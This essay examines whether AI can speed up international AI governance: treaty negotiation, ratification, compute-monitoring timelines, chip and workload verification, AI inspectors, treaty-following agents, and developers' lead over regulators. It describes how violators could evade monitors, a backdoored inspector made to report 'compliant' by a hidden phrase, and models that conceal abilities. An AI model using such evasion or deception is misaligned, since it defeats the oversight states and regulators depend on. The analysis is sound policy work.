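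Negotiators spent hours that night on a handful of words. AI could have suggested many alternatives in minutes, but faster analysis does little to overcome a delay that one side wants. A government that opposes a binding treaty would presumably reject any wording that committed it to one. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Yet Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook immediately, and the consensus rule let other countries block them.

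When talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban on landmines, Canada invited willing states in October 1996 to negotiate one separately. They signed a treaty 14 months later, and it entered into force in March 1999. They did this without modern AI, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Some observers now want a similar process for autonomous weapons. It would probably be faster but leave out the countries with the most advanced weapons.

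The sceptics' explanation better fits both the autonomous weapons talks and the long wait for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The optimists are more persuasive about the technical work that comes before a deal. AI can help have a treaty ready for when states' interests overlap, but it can do much less to bring about that overlap.

The same progress that makes AI a better negotiator could also make states' interests harder to reconcile. As Daley argues, a state that comes to expect lasting dominance from its lead has less reason to accept even limited monitoring.

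### The UN and Paris initiatives

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and help for countries that cannot yet apply them. He said the ability to govern AI must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself" (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

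A year is very short compared with the time the treaties above took. The Council of Europe needed about two years just to write its AI convention. Guterres was asking states to begin discussions, so they still had to agree on a mandate, and his term ends in December. A non-binding framework could be ready in time because it would not need ratification. AI could help by comparing existing national tests and drafting a common version, which is a large part of the technical work.

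The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how quickly a declaration can attract support. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed on 9 November, including the UK, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

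The signatories of the Paris Call promised to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. But they promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a French safety group criticized the call for lacking enforcement power. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories.

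Macron wants companies to accept the principles as a condition of market access. That would put commercial pressure on developers whose governments had not signed. It would also bring back some of the delay the declaration avoided, because each country would have to decide what counted as acceptance and probably write it into law.

### Ratification as a limit

Ratification can limit the overall speed-up even when AI shortens negotiation. Suppose a treaty takes 24 months to negotiate and 18 months to ratify. If AI halves the negotiation time, the total falls from 42 months to 30, which is 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require cutting negotiation to three months or shortening ratification too.

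Some treaties set a minimum delay before they can take effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention could not enter into force until two years after it opened for signature, however quickly states ratified it. This gave states and the future inspectorate time to prepare. AI might make a shorter minimum practical by drafting national laws and training materials, but negotiators would have to choose the minimum before they knew how well the tools worked.

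States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. They applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war agreement on world trade, this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. In the 42-month example, provisional application from the day of signature, together with AI help that halved the negotiation, would reduce the wait to 12 months, which is 3.5 times as fast. Most of that gain would come from provisional application rather than from AI.

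Provisional application lets a government accept duties before its legislature has approved them, which may be illegal in some countries and unpopular in others. It would help if the duties expired unless the legislature ratified the agreement within, say, two years. For matters that change often, the easier amendment procedures used in ozone and shipping treaties could spare states from ratifying every update.

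A treaty can move quickly through these stages and still fail. Many states may sign but few ratify, or states may ratify without passing the laws needed to make companies comply. Negotiators working to a deadline may also settle on a vague phrase that each side reads differently. AI makes such phrases easier to produce, and the disagreement may surface only when one state accuses another of cheating. Before signing, governments could ask each delegation to apply the text to the same hypothetical cases, to check whether they agree on what it requires.

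## Monitoring compliance with agreements and rules

Once a treaty takes effect, each member has to check whether the others are complying. Suppose the treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. With chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a violator would need roughly 32,000 of them to reach that limit in 90 days. That many chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, which satellites may reveal. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one for customers.

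Monitoring this treaty would involve six steps.

| Step | What happens | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | States list their data centres, chips and large training runs | Compiling the lists and finding gaps | Getting companies and ministries to disclose |
| Collect data | Meters, cameras and chips record activity | Very little | Building and installing the equipment |
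| Detect anomalies | Analysts compare the records with the declarations | Most of the work | Confirming the unusual cases |
| Inspect | Inspectors visit a site, count chips and question staff | Planning the visit and reading documents | Permission, travel and physical checks |
| Judge | Officials decide whether the evidence shows a breach | Organising the evidence | Hearing the accused state and reaching agreement |
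| Respond | States demand a halt, impose penalties or leave the treaty | Preparing options | The political decision |

Suppose that sites send in their data every 30 days, analysts need 20 days to find something odd, and the state takes 15 days to explain it. Arranging access then takes 10 days, the inspection 15 and the judgement 30. Establishing a breach could therefore take 120 days. If AI made the analysis ten times as fast, the total would fall to 102 days, making the whole process only 1.2 times as fast. Daily reports would save another 29 days, reducing the total to 73.

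A monitor has to detect a prohibited training run before it ends, because a finished model is easy to copy and hide. If the run takes 90 days, a monitor that needs 102 days will be too late, but one that needs 73 will have 17 days left to demand a halt. With daily reports but no faster analysis, detection would take 91 days, so the monitor needs both improvements. A violator with twice as many chips could finish in 45 days, before even the faster monitor detected the run.

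### Tracking chips and checking workloads

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually provide largely independent evidence. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

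The simplest way to track chips is to send people to count them. The *Summary* from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, also describes chips that confirm their location by replying to signals from several servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, it must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. A well-resourced state could still extract a chip's secret key and have another machine reply in its place, so chips would need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on this method.

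Inspectors could check declared workloads by having a data centre log what its chips do, then rerunning a random sample of the logged work on hardware both sides trust. If the operator had falsified 5% of the entries, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The operator could also leave work out of the log, so inspectors would compare the logged work with the site's power use. AI could help by learning which patterns of power use and network traffic indicate training.

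Inspections need permission and travel, but MIRI thinks they could start almost immediately with current technology. Baker and colleagues similarly expect the personnel-based layers to provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They warn that states could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how many years verification would take to develop. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Elsewhere they describe the wait as "a few years". One scheme would require special hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for analysing secret material. The estimate allows for difficult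 conditions, including training spread over many small sites and military use of AI. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

AI could speed up the research in that programme much more than the construction. It could help model the power use of different workloads or search for ways to fool a sensor, but factories would still have to make the devices and technicians would have to install them. If two of the five years were research and AI made the research ten times as fast, the programme would take 3.2 years. If governments instead started two years earlier without AI, they would finish slightly sooner, and they could start before agreeing on a treaty.

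### Nuclear monitoring and financial supervision

The largest reported reduction in workload is in nuclear safeguards, the checks that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear authority, have to review thousands of hours of footage from cameras that record nuclear sites between inspections. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes an AI tool that can cut the number of events needing close review from 700 to 11 over six months. Inspectors still decide what the events mean.

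The time saved is probably smaller, because the remaining events are likely to need the most attention. If each of those 11 takes half an hour and each of the others takes a minute, total review time falls from 17 hours to 5.5, or by about 68%. Inspectors also have to help train the tool. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues explain in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (2026) that the tool needs a separate model for each camera and area of interest, because sites and activities vary so much. The Joint Research Centre, which developed the tool, reports no loss of quality, but a published rate of missed events would make that easier to judge.

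Other tools divide the work in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, collects news, research papers and social media posts twice a day, and AI ranks them by likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). In a training exercise for surveillance reviewers, an AI tool processed images overnight and participants saw the results on the final day (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026, *FatCat*).

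Krawec notes that the IAEA draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year, so unless that schedule changes, faster review will make the evaluation more thorough but won't produce conclusions sooner. In January 2025, participants in the workshop behind the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* concluded that AI could not replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a state accused of a breach will still want people to take responsibility for the accusation.

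In test-ban monitoring, AI has found more events but also created more work. Software in Vienna combines signals from a worldwide network of stations into lists of possible earthquakes and explosions. The automatic lists are ready one, four and six hours after the data arrive, but the analyst-reviewed list takes two days or more. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* compares results before and after analysts began using NET-VISA, a statistical program that suggests events the main software has missed. The analysts' list grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day, while the number of events found by scanning for missed ones rose by 17.9%. The comparison covers different years, so other changes may have contributed.

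The main software also produces many false alarms. In a data set studied in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026), experts rejected more than 58% of the automatically generated events. One reason is that the software considers only the stations that detected something. If a nearby station that should have detected an explosion recorded nothing, an analyst treats that as evidence against the event. The paper presents a screening tool that also weighs missing detections and shows the analyst which part of the evidence doesn't fit. Verification of an AI treaty could use similar reasoning, since a data centre declared idle should not be drawing full power.

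Financial supervisors are at an earlier stage. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, in addition to the roughly 35,500 firms it already regulates, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). AI may therefore do little more than prevent a drop in the scrutiny each firm receives. In October the authority's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that AI agents could help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while specialists kept the difficult judgements (EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*). The authority was still considering this, as it was the "first responder" for market monitoring that Rathi described in June, so there is not yet evidence of time saved.

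### When alerts outnumber inspectors

AI can produce alerts much faster than people can investigate them. Treaty violations are also likely to be rare, so even an accurate detector may produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a monitor examines *n* lawful workloads and *v* violations a year. Its detector catches a share *d* of the violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of the lawful workloads. The number of alerts is

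A = d × v + f × n

If inspectors can investigate only *K* of the *A* alerts and choose them at random, they should expect to find d × v × K/A violations. The table assumes 100,000 workloads, of which 10 are violations, and enough inspectors to investigate 200 alerts.

| Detector | Violations flagged | Lawful workloads flagged | Total alerts | Violations the inspectors find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
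| Original | 90% | 1% | 1,009 | 1.8 |
| More sensitive | 99% | 3% | 3,010 | 0.7 |
| More selective | 80% | 0.1% | 108 | 8 |

With so few inspectors, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few violations. The more sensitive detector misses almost no violations, but inspectors using it find fewer than half as many as they do with the original. The selective detector misses two violations in ten, but it produces few enough alerts for inspectors to investigate them all.

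Even the original detector would strain a large inspectorate. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility. If each alert took one activity, an inspectorate of that size would spend about a third of its annual activities on the detector's 1,009 alerts, leaving fewer for routine visits.

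In practice, inspectors would prioritize alerts instead of choosing at random. AI could rank the alerts by how suspicious they looked, or ask operators for explanations and dismiss alerts that had a good explanation. If this removed 90% of the false alarms and none of the real violations, the original detector would leave 109 alerts, few enough to investigate them all. But violators would learn which explanations worked. They could also run lawful workloads that looked suspicious to keep inspectors busy.

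A backlog of alerts can be a sign of trouble not only when it grows but also when it shrinks, if staff have raised the alert threshold to make the work manageable. The inspectorate could check for this by secretly adding invented violations to its own data and counting how many reach an inspector.

AI can increase the number of inspections somewhat by taking over desk work. If inspectors spend 40% of their time reviewing records and AI does 90% of that, each inspection takes 36% less staff time, and the same people can carry out about 1.6 times as many. The rest of the work happens at the site. For its third large practice inspection, the test-ban organisation planned six weeks in Namibia in October and November 2026. It said that "final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground", according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025).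 Because the test-ban treaty is not in force, no state can yet demand a real inspection under it, however good the seismic analysis is.

### AI inspectors that report only a verdict

An AI inspector would examine a state's secrets and report only whether the state had complied with an agreement. This might reduce the fear of spying, which helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. MIRI suggests that AI could classify workloads or evaluate models without leaking sensitive data, and Forethought has proposed an AI arms inspector on the same principle.

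For the training limit, such an inspection might work as follows:

1. Both states agree on the inspector's software and the question it will answer, such as whether a data centre's workloads stayed below 10²⁶ operations.
2. They install the software on computers that both have examined, with no outside connection.
3. The inspected state loads its training code, logs and data.
4. The AI compares these with each other and with readings from power meters, and may rerun parts of the training.
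5. It reports "compliant", "not compliant" or "unclear", and the two sides watch as technicians erase or destroy the memory.

An AI inspector that answers only yes or no could remove much of the delay in negotiating what human inspectors may see. It could also limit leaks, because a single yes-or-no answer reveals very little. Repeated questions weaken this protection, since 20 well-chosen ones can distinguish about a million possibilities. A treaty would therefore need to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

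Each side would have to trust an AI system that someone else may have built. If the inspecting state trained it, the inspected state would worry that it could leak secrets through which verdict it gave or when. The inspecting state would worry that a system trained by the inspected state could be made to report "compliant" by a hidden phrase in the logs. Buying the system from a neutral country would help only if both sides trusted that country and its suppliers.

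The states could examine the software together, but reading the billions of numbers in an AI model does not reliably show how it will behave. They could do most of the work with a simple program that adds up operations, which is much easier to check, and use the AI only where judgement is needed, such as deciding whether a log accurately describes what the code does. Each side could also supply its own AI inspector, with humans inspecting whenever the results differ. This would protect against a biased inspector but double the number of systems that could leak information.

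Trusting the computers raises similar problems. Baker and colleagues want open chip designs and ways to scan a finished chip to confirm that it matches its design. They list both as unsolved research problems, so an AI inspector that reports only a verdict may not be usable until hardware advances, even if a suitable AI model already exists.

The inspected state might also load false data, such as the records of a different training run. Even a perfect AI inspector would then accurately describe the wrong run. The power meters and rerun samples would have to link the records to the actual chips, so the AI inspector could not replace the slower work of installing equipment.

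A verdict of "not compliant" would be hard to act on if it came without reasons. The accused state could blame a software fault, and the accuser could not point to the evidence without breaking the promise of secrecy. The verdict might therefore work best as a trigger for a human inspection with wider access, agreed to by both sides in advance. That would make the final judgement more credible but bring back the delays of getting permission and travelling.

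### Treaty-Following AI

Another proposal is to prevent violations rather than detect them. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents that generally obey the state that uses them but refuse actions that would violate a particular treaty. If an official told such an agent to start a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the agent would compare the request with the treaty's limit and decline. It could do this in seconds, before any data reached a monitor.

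The proposal is attractive mainly because states might accept less intrusive monitoring if they could rely on each other's agents. It also addresses the danger, which ordinary monitoring may miss, that an agent could break a treaty or exploit a loophole in it without orders. A treaty could require all of a government's research agents to follow the same limits, so that a careless official could not breach them by accident.

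The agents would also have to interpret the treaty. The operation limit is easy to apply, but an agent might struggle to decide whether two linked training runs count as one. The article discusses having agents apply the Vienna Convention's general rules of treaty interpretation, or creating special bodies to settle disputes. If those bodies took months to answer, agents would either stop lawful work in the meantime or proceed with something that might be a breach.

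Verification is a greater difficulty, because a state can show its rivals an agent that follows the treaty and secretly use a different one. It can also retrain the agent, give it false information about the size of a run, or have people start the run by hand. MIRI points out that no existing defence can stop a determined attacker who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from bypassing its instructions. A government would normally have the weights of its own agents, so it would be well placed to remove the restriction.

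Other states would therefore need to verify which model was running on which chips, and that no hidden chips were running anything else. The layered methods try to solve the same two problems for training runs. Treaty-following agents could make compliance more reliable in a state that intends to comply, but unless strong verification already exists, they provide little protection against a state that intends to cheat.

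The proposal might still speed up monitoring in a state that accepted checks on its models. Inspectors could confirm that every agent in a data centre was an approved version, which is a narrower task than reviewing everything the agents had done. They would also have to keep testing the approved versions, because an agent that refuses obvious violations may not recognise one that someone has split into harmless-looking tasks.

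### Whether AI helps the monitor more than the violator

Optimists expect AI to help monitors more than violators because cheating leaves traces in many places. A secret training run affects chip purchases, electricity use, network traffic and the work of engineers, and the violator has to make all of these consistent with a false story. If five independent sources of evidence each had a 30% chance of revealing the run, the chance that at least one would reveal it is 83%. AI can compare such sources continuously, which few agencies have enough staff to do. The IAEA already relies on such comparisons, checking states' reports against inspections and public information.

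But the violator can use a model that is good at finding inconsistencies to remove them from the false story before submitting it. If one system has forged the records behind several of the five sources, those sources are no longer independent. Participants in the IAEA workshop warned that AI could generate disinformation on an unprecedented scale and might help with sensitive stages of producing nuclear material.

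AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a violation. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. If 100 people work on a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If AI agents replace 90 of them, the chance falls to about 10%. This would weaken the verification layers that need the least preparation, while AI speeds up the research that states might want to hide.

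Violators may also need to hide less hardware. If better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, 3,200 chips could produce a model that used to need 32,000, and the run would fall below the treaty's limit. Violators could also split a larger run among many small sites, and Harack and colleagues assume for planning purposes that this will be possible with little loss of efficiency.

Whether AI helps monitors more than violators depends largely on where the evidence comes from. It probably helps the monitor more when the monitor controls the sensors, as with trusted power meters in a declared data centre, because better analysis extracts more information from data the violator cannot easily change. It probably helps the violator more when the evidence consists of documents the violator wrote, or when the monitor is relying mainly on an insider to talk. Monitors also need permission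 to install their sensors, while violators can use new AI tools as soon as they have them. Developers and their governments may have the best tools before an international inspectorate does.

Exercises could replace some of this speculation with measurements. One team would use AI to hide a training run in a real data centre, and another would use AI to find it. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show whether detection was becoming easier or harder. Monitors who had succeeded only against last year's models would have little reason for confidence. Baker and colleagues recommend such adversarial testing for the technical layers.

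### Inspection rules that need constant revision

Even a good inspection procedure may become outdated as the technology it covers changes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They observe that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need to revise their procedures continuously.

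AI could help revise an old procedure by testing it against new training methods and drafting a replacement. Members would still have to approve the new version, since it might expose more of their secrets. Under a tacit acceptance rule with a one-year wait, the shortest that the shipping convention SOLAS allows, a procedure could be two AI cycles old when it took effect. A treaty could let the inspectorate change technical details on its own, within limits on what inspectors may see. That would be much faster, but states might insist on narrow limits.

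The people who apply the procedures also need time to learn them. Inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can serve for at most seven years, which would span 3.5 to 14 AI cycles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this cap for a loss of expertise there. They estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that used AI could manage with fewer specialists, but it would still need some who could tell when the AI was wrong, and AI companies would want to hire the same people.

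For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new organisation with its own inspectors. In their data, inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to check each other. Their proposed network would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and inspectors would visit sites that looked unusual.

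They also want some anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, a state usually has to accuse another before a special inspection can happen, and states have been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally. An automatic trigger could save months of diplomatic hesitation, more than faster analysis alone would. But members would have to agree in advance on how unusual the data must be, and revise that threshold as AI changed. If it were too low, false alarms would use up the inspectors' time and the members' patience, and if it were too high, the inspectorate would still have to wait for a state to make an accusation.

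## The developers' head start and how it might be narrowed

The developers' head start is the time during which they can use their newest AI models but inspectors and regulators cannot. A long head start would undermine the symmetry argument's premise that governments can use comparable AI. Developers cause part of the delay by using models privately before release, but governments cause a good deal of it through slow purchasing and small budgets.

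### What a lag costs

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, a government that is *L* months behind uses models whose horizon is shorter by a factor of

2^(L/d)

At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lag reduces the length of tasks a model can do by a factor of about 3.2. The best public models can do tasks of up to 27 hours, so a model six months older would manage about 8.5 hours. The table compares the current doubling time with the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

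| Lag | Doublings at 3.6 months | Factor at 3.6 months | Factor at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.13 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 60 days | 0.55 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Six months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Twelve months | 3.3 | 10 | 3.3 |

A ministry that has always taken six months to approve a new model is therefore further behind than it used to be.

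The factor of 3.2 compares the length of tasks that models can do, so an agency with the older model would not necessarily work 3.2 times more slowly. Its staff would have to do more of the long tasks themselves, but the agency might notice no difference on short ones.

Successive delays add up. If a developer uses a model privately for three months, a government takes six months to approve it, and officials need three months to learn to use it well, the total lag is a year and the factor is 10. Officials could shorten this by practising on an older model while they wait for approval. A shortage of money, by contrast, limits how much AI an agency can use even after it has access to the newest model.

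### Private use, purchasing and practice

Developers use some models internally without ever releasing them. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were "heavily" using Model 2, which it had no plans to release, for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal purposes, and Model 2 was a smaller improvement than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

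By late November the gap seemed larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there were debating whether to keep future models internal. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but some evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. If a developer never releases a model, governments without special access have to wait until another company releases one as good.

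Governments can also lose access to models they already use. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude early in 2026 and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. The government also ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the order was struck down in August. Agencies could still buy from other leading developers, so the delay to their work was shorter than the dispute. But staff who have adapted their tests and prompts to one company's models may need weeks to adapt them to another's.

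Learning to use a model well takes time too. Mink, who writes for the newsletter The Rundown AI, argued in September that early access lets AI companies work out how to use a new model in research, and that their large budgets let them apply those methods widely. By mid-August the typical OpenAI researcher was running four agents at once. An official who gets the same model months later still has to learn how to divide work among agents and check the results. Mink also said this advantage is hard to measure.

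### The gap in spending

OpenAI's median researcher used $14 worth of AI a day in late March. The figure had risen to more than $600 by mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI put it at $2,400 in November. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day.

Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, more than four times the highest salary that Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate for an international inspector. Giving each of the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit the same amount of AI would cost $21.6 million a year. At the UK AI Security Institute or the US testing centre, it would cost $60 million a year for every hundred staff.

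These figures use the prices that customers pay. OpenAI's own cost of running its models is presumably lower, but a government would pay the full price unless it negotiated a discount. An agency that matched a developer's spending in these figures could therefore actually be spending far more.

The speed of the increase may be harder to deal with than the amount. Suppose an agency had budgeted $3,500 per person for the next year, based on OpenAI's median in March. At November's rate, that money would have lasted a day and a half. Governments usually set budgets a year or more ahead, so an agency would need either a reserve or permission to move money from other uses.

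But regulators don't need to match this spending. OpenAI's researchers are trying to build better models, which takes many experiments, and some of their agents' work may have little value. Reading a company's safety report or comparing two drafts of a rule requires much less spending. The comparison with OpenAI matters more for bodies that test the newest models, since their work most resembles the developers' own.

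### What developers know about their models

A developer also has information that outsiders lack. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it did not indicate how close the company was to a factor of 2.

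The difference matters because the company's safety policy attaches consequences to crossing such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 83 days after news of Anthropic's report, which is about three-quarters of the time it takes the time horizon to double.

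On the same day, METR published its assessment of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A regulator would want this information to predict how much faster it must work.

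Anthropic's reason is serious. If competitors learned which methods worked best, development might speed up further and governance would have even more to catch up with. But this is a much weaker argument against showing the evidence to an official who is legally bound to keep it secret than against publishing it. A law could require developers to give an agency the unredacted version while the public gets the redacted one. The agency would then need security good enough to protect secrets worth billions of dollars.

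The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under stricter terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic made no redactions. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen much more, including more that the company wanted to hide. The November terms were better for readers in one respect, because METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

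### Depending on the developers' tools

Regulators who use AI will often have to buy it from companies they regulate. The UK AI Security Institute already relies on Petri, a model-testing tool that Anthropic developed before handing it to a non-profit. During its study of Anthropic, METR took no payment from the company but used its free tokens (units of AI use), mostly to analyse data.

Agencies could lose access to the AI models they rely on. In June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the controls stayed in force for 18 days. An agency that used those models for monitoring would have had to switch to another or stop work. A developer could also withdraw access, or raise its prices once an agency had no practical alternative.

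Another danger is that if agency officials send their questions to the developer's servers, the company may be able to infer which of its practices they suspect. The model might also assess its maker too favorably. Staff could test for this by giving it the same evidence twice, with the names of two companies swapped, and comparing the answers. The test would detect a simple preference, but not a blind spot that the model shares with the systems it is examining.

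The people who check AI companies can become dependent on them as well. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A government inspector depends less on a company's goodwill but may be just as interested in a job there.

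Using models from at least two developers would reduce most of these risks. An agency could also run an open model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers, where no supplier could watch or interrupt the work. If the best open model were six months behind, its time horizon would be 3.2 times shorter. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for sensitive work that an older model can already do, but a poor one for testing the most advanced systems.

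### Tasks that an older model can do

The head start matters less for tasks whose difficulty stays the same. Grouping near-identical comments on a draft rule, for example, is no harder this year than last, so once a model does it well, a better one adds little. The same is true of translating treaty amendments or finding gaps in a list of data centres. For such tasks, an agency might gain more from a cheap, familiar model than from the newest one.

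Other tasks get harder as developers' models improve, because officials are working against someone who has those models. An inspector may have to find inconsistencies in records that a better AI has forged. A tester may have to notice that a model is concealing an ability, and a security team has to repair flaws before an attacker's AI finds them. A lag behind developers does the most harm in these tasks, and it remains harmful however good the agency's own model becomes.

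Developers have started giving defenders early access for this reason. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. The Blaze lists Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, among the members. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use about two months later, so the defenders had roughly half a doubling time to prepare. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

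These programmes show that a developer can give defenders early access to a model without giving it to everyone. They provide less evidence about whether regulators would get the same access, because the developer chooses who takes part. It has an obvious interest in helping a bank repair its software, but a weaker one in helping an agency find fault with the developer.

### Early access and evaluators inside laboratories

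Early access helps officials more if it begins when the developer starts using a model than if it begins shortly before release. Suppose a company uses a model privately for four months before releasing it. If officials get access 30 days before release, the longest period in the US government's voluntary scheme, they are still three months behind, and the factor falls only from 2.2 to 1.8. If they get access on the first day of internal use, this part of the head start disappears.

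Putting evaluators inside the company comes closest to that. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to other organisations. It wanted expert evaluators who held no shares in the company and did not depend on it for money or operations. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), although Anthropic could still require redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

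Outside assessment has needed few staff so far. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. A permanent team of that size at each of four companies would require ten people. Rival companies have also accepted outside testers at the same time. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes a project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish.

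An evaluator inside a company can see a new model as soon as the staff do, but government officials learn only what the evaluator is allowed to pass on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law, modeled on bank supervision, that requires evaluators inside AI companies. Bank supervisors work for a public authority with powers of its own, so the comparison would be closer if the evaluators could report everything to a government agency and the company could not end their access.

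### Faster purchasing and reserved computation

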